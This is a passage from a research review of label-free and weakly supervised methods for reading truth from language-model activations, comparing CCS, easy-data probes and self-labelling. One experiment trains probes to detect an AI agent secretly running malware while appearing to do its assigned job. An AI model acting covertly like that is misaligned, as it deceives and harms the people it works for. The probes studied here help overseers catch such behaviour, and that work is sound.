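*Quirky Language Models* also tests training a probe on the new questions instead of freezing it. Training CCS on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, lowered its share of the gap from 0.54 to 0.15 and its AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.58. The principal component's share of the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.36. The paper concludes that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

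A likely reason is that the full set varies in more ways, such as whose name is in the prompt and how hard the question is, and an unsupervised search can find any of these variations instead of truth. Results on one of the models, Mistral 7B, fit this explanation. When the researchers phrased the questions in ten or more styles instead of one, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions fell from 0.67 to −0.01, no better than the floor. Logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

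In one exception, where every varied text ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", the principal component trained on all the data recovered 0.67 of the gap, slightly more than logistic regression's 0.65. The difference of averages did better than both, at 0.78. So training without labels on the new questions can work if the prompt focuses the model on truth, but one favourable result on one model is weak support for relying on it.

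### Easy labels, no labels and both

Canavan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in 2026. They assume that a researcher has unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a language model with no training beyond its original pretraining. Their easy task is comparing numbers, with statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" from Marks and Tegmark's data. These are the main methods:

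| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| CCS, principal component | Unlabelled examples of the hard task |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Labels the model gives the hard examples, fed back to it as worked examples over several rounds |
| Easy-data probe | Labelled number comparisons |
| Mixture | The CCS loss on the hard task plus labelled number comparisons |
| Ensembles | 128 or 256 random directions or principal components, combined by a weighted vote |
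| Supervised ceiling | Labelled examples of the hard task |

The ensembles come in two versions. One reverses a direction's votes if they mostly disagree with the ensemble so far. The other gives more weight to directions that do well on the number comparisons.

The researchers train the supervised ceiling on labels from the same task they test it on, so it measures what the activations contain rather than how well a supervised probe generalizes. The fair comparison for CCS is the easy-data probe, which is trained on labels but tested on a very different task.

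#### When nearly every example is safe

One task is to spot malicious computer commands. Each example is a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent ran, either while doing its assigned job or while secretly trying to download and run a dummy malware file. In practice, almost all the examples collected would be safe, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, the easy-data probe was the only method without labels for the task to pass an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version, where CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set. Training on number comparisons therefore helped to detect malware with the larger model, but it was no substitute for suitable data with the smaller one.

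The easy-data probe had an advantage because it never trained on the unbalanced set, so the imbalance couldn't harm it. CCS would share that advantage if researchers trained it on other, balanced data and then froze it. So this result counts against training on the new questions, as the results with Bob did, more than against training without labels.

The dataset also has a flaw that could inflate some probes' scores. In 58% of the safe sequences, at least one command came from a weaker language model, but none of the malicious sequences do, so a probe could score well by recognising the weaker model's style. The probe trained on number comparisons could not have learned that shortcut from its training data, which makes its score of 0.87 more convincing than the same score from a probe trained on the command sequences.

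#### A professor's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues had shown that inserted words and opinions could mislead CCS. Canavan and colleagues extended the test to methods that use easy labels. They gave the model two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and altered the example in one of three ways:

- **Sycophancy:** the prompt mentions that a professor gave the answer reached by one of the solutions, chosen at random.
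- **Punctuation:** one solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops.
- **Tense:** one solution is in the past or future tense.

Adding the professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation and within 2 with altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than the other changes do. Some of the drop may also come from probes that still track what the model represents as true. In ordinary text a professor's answer is evidence about which solution is right, and nothing in the prompt shows that the researchers chose this one at random. Punctuation and tense carry no such evidence, which is consistent with their smaller effect.

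Attempts to repair CCS have had mixed results. The repair in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* averages the two halves of each contrast pair, groups similar pairs together, and subtracts the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each group. If half the prompts end in one random word and half in another, the grouping separates them, and the subtraction removes most of the words' effect. On Mistral 7B, this raised CCS from 53% to 77% and the principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression trained on labels for the same task scored 94%. But when Canavan and colleagues applied the repair to the examples with a professor, it did not appreciably improve the results.

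#### True, or left-wing?

The political data are more realistic because nobody had to insert a distraction. Each statement comes from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and has two uncorrelated labels, one for whether it is factually correct and one for its political leaning. The question in the prompt is either whether the statement is correct or whether it is left-wing.

When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels. The same was true when the prompt asked about correctness, except for the ensembles of principal components. Even the probe trained to tell true from false on labelled number comparisons agreed more with the leaning labels.

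It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the probes. Checking a politician's claim often takes detailed knowledge, and the 8-billion-parameter model had to judge each one without writing out its reasoning. It may represent the political leaning of most statements but the accuracy of only a few. The result shows that a probe can switch from tracking truth to tracking a different property without any sign of the change, but it doesn't show that the model contained a clear truth signal that the probe failed to find.

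Results were similar on comments from a news website. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments. Except for bootstrapped prompting, every method without labels for this task agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more.

The mixture of CCS with easy labels is close to the proposal in *Quirky Language Models* for a supervised probe that also favours consistency. In these experiments, the mixture and the ensembles sometimes helped, but neither was reliable across the datasets. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people use these methods when they have no labels to reveal a mistake.

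#### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good probe should give them middling scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They measured relative confidence as

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, P for those of the political claims, and μ for the average of each group. The measure approaches 1 if the mathematics scores spread widely and the political ones cluster among them. It equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores look the same.

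Every method without labels for the task stayed below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. If both groups have the same average, a value of 0.6 means that the mathematics scores spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones. CCS had a different problem, since it mostly sorted the examples by the dataset they came from. (Canavan and colleagues concede that such a stark mixture is unrealistic.)

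Neither kind of training prepares a probe for questions that have no definite answer. The CCS loss rewards confident answers to every question, and the number comparisons always have a definite answer. The supervised ceiling did well because its training set a target of 0.5 for the political claims. This requires unusual labels that mark a question as having no answer.

### Labels that the model writes for itself

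CCS is no longer the strongest method that works without labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of labels that fit together in the model's own judgement. It doesn't use a probe. It scores a proposed set of labels D by

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

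The sum is large if the model can predict each example's label yᵢ from the example xᵢ and all the other labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The search starts with about eight examples that have random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or show them to it as worked examples. These are the accuracies in per cent:

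| Task | Training on reference labels | Training on the model's own labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing an author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | not reported |

On the third task, the reference labels are single human judgements, and the model's own labels outperform them. On the fourth, the human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. CCS does far worse than supervised training, even though its figures use the best layer and the better sign. This gap is therefore a weakness of CCS rather than of label-free methods in general.

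These near-ties would be an ideal starting point for testing whether matching unseen labels deserves extra credit, because a model trained on reference labels and one trained on its own labels have almost equal accuracy. But the table's test questions are of the same kind as the training questions, so the results don't show which model would hold up better on a new kind.

Wen and colleagues ran a larger experiment that goes partly beyond the training task. They trained two reward models, which score an assistant's replies, one on human labels and one on labels from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model judged the assistants, so the scores measure agreement with its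 preferences.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems is better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's representation of poem quality singles out the sun. Labels could have conveyed the preference, but a label-free search can find only distinctions that the model already makes readily.

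The mistakes in the model's own labels are not random either. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as inaccurate as the model's own, and training on them gave clearly worse results. They suspect that the model's own labels work better because they match its understanding of the task. If so, the errors in those labels probably come from that understanding too, and would be likely to recur on new questions.

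The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested included bootstrapped prompting, which is related to this method but needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the task was to identify factually correct political statements, it sorted them more by political leaning than by factual correctness. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, it did well on the mathematics but was overconfident about the politics.
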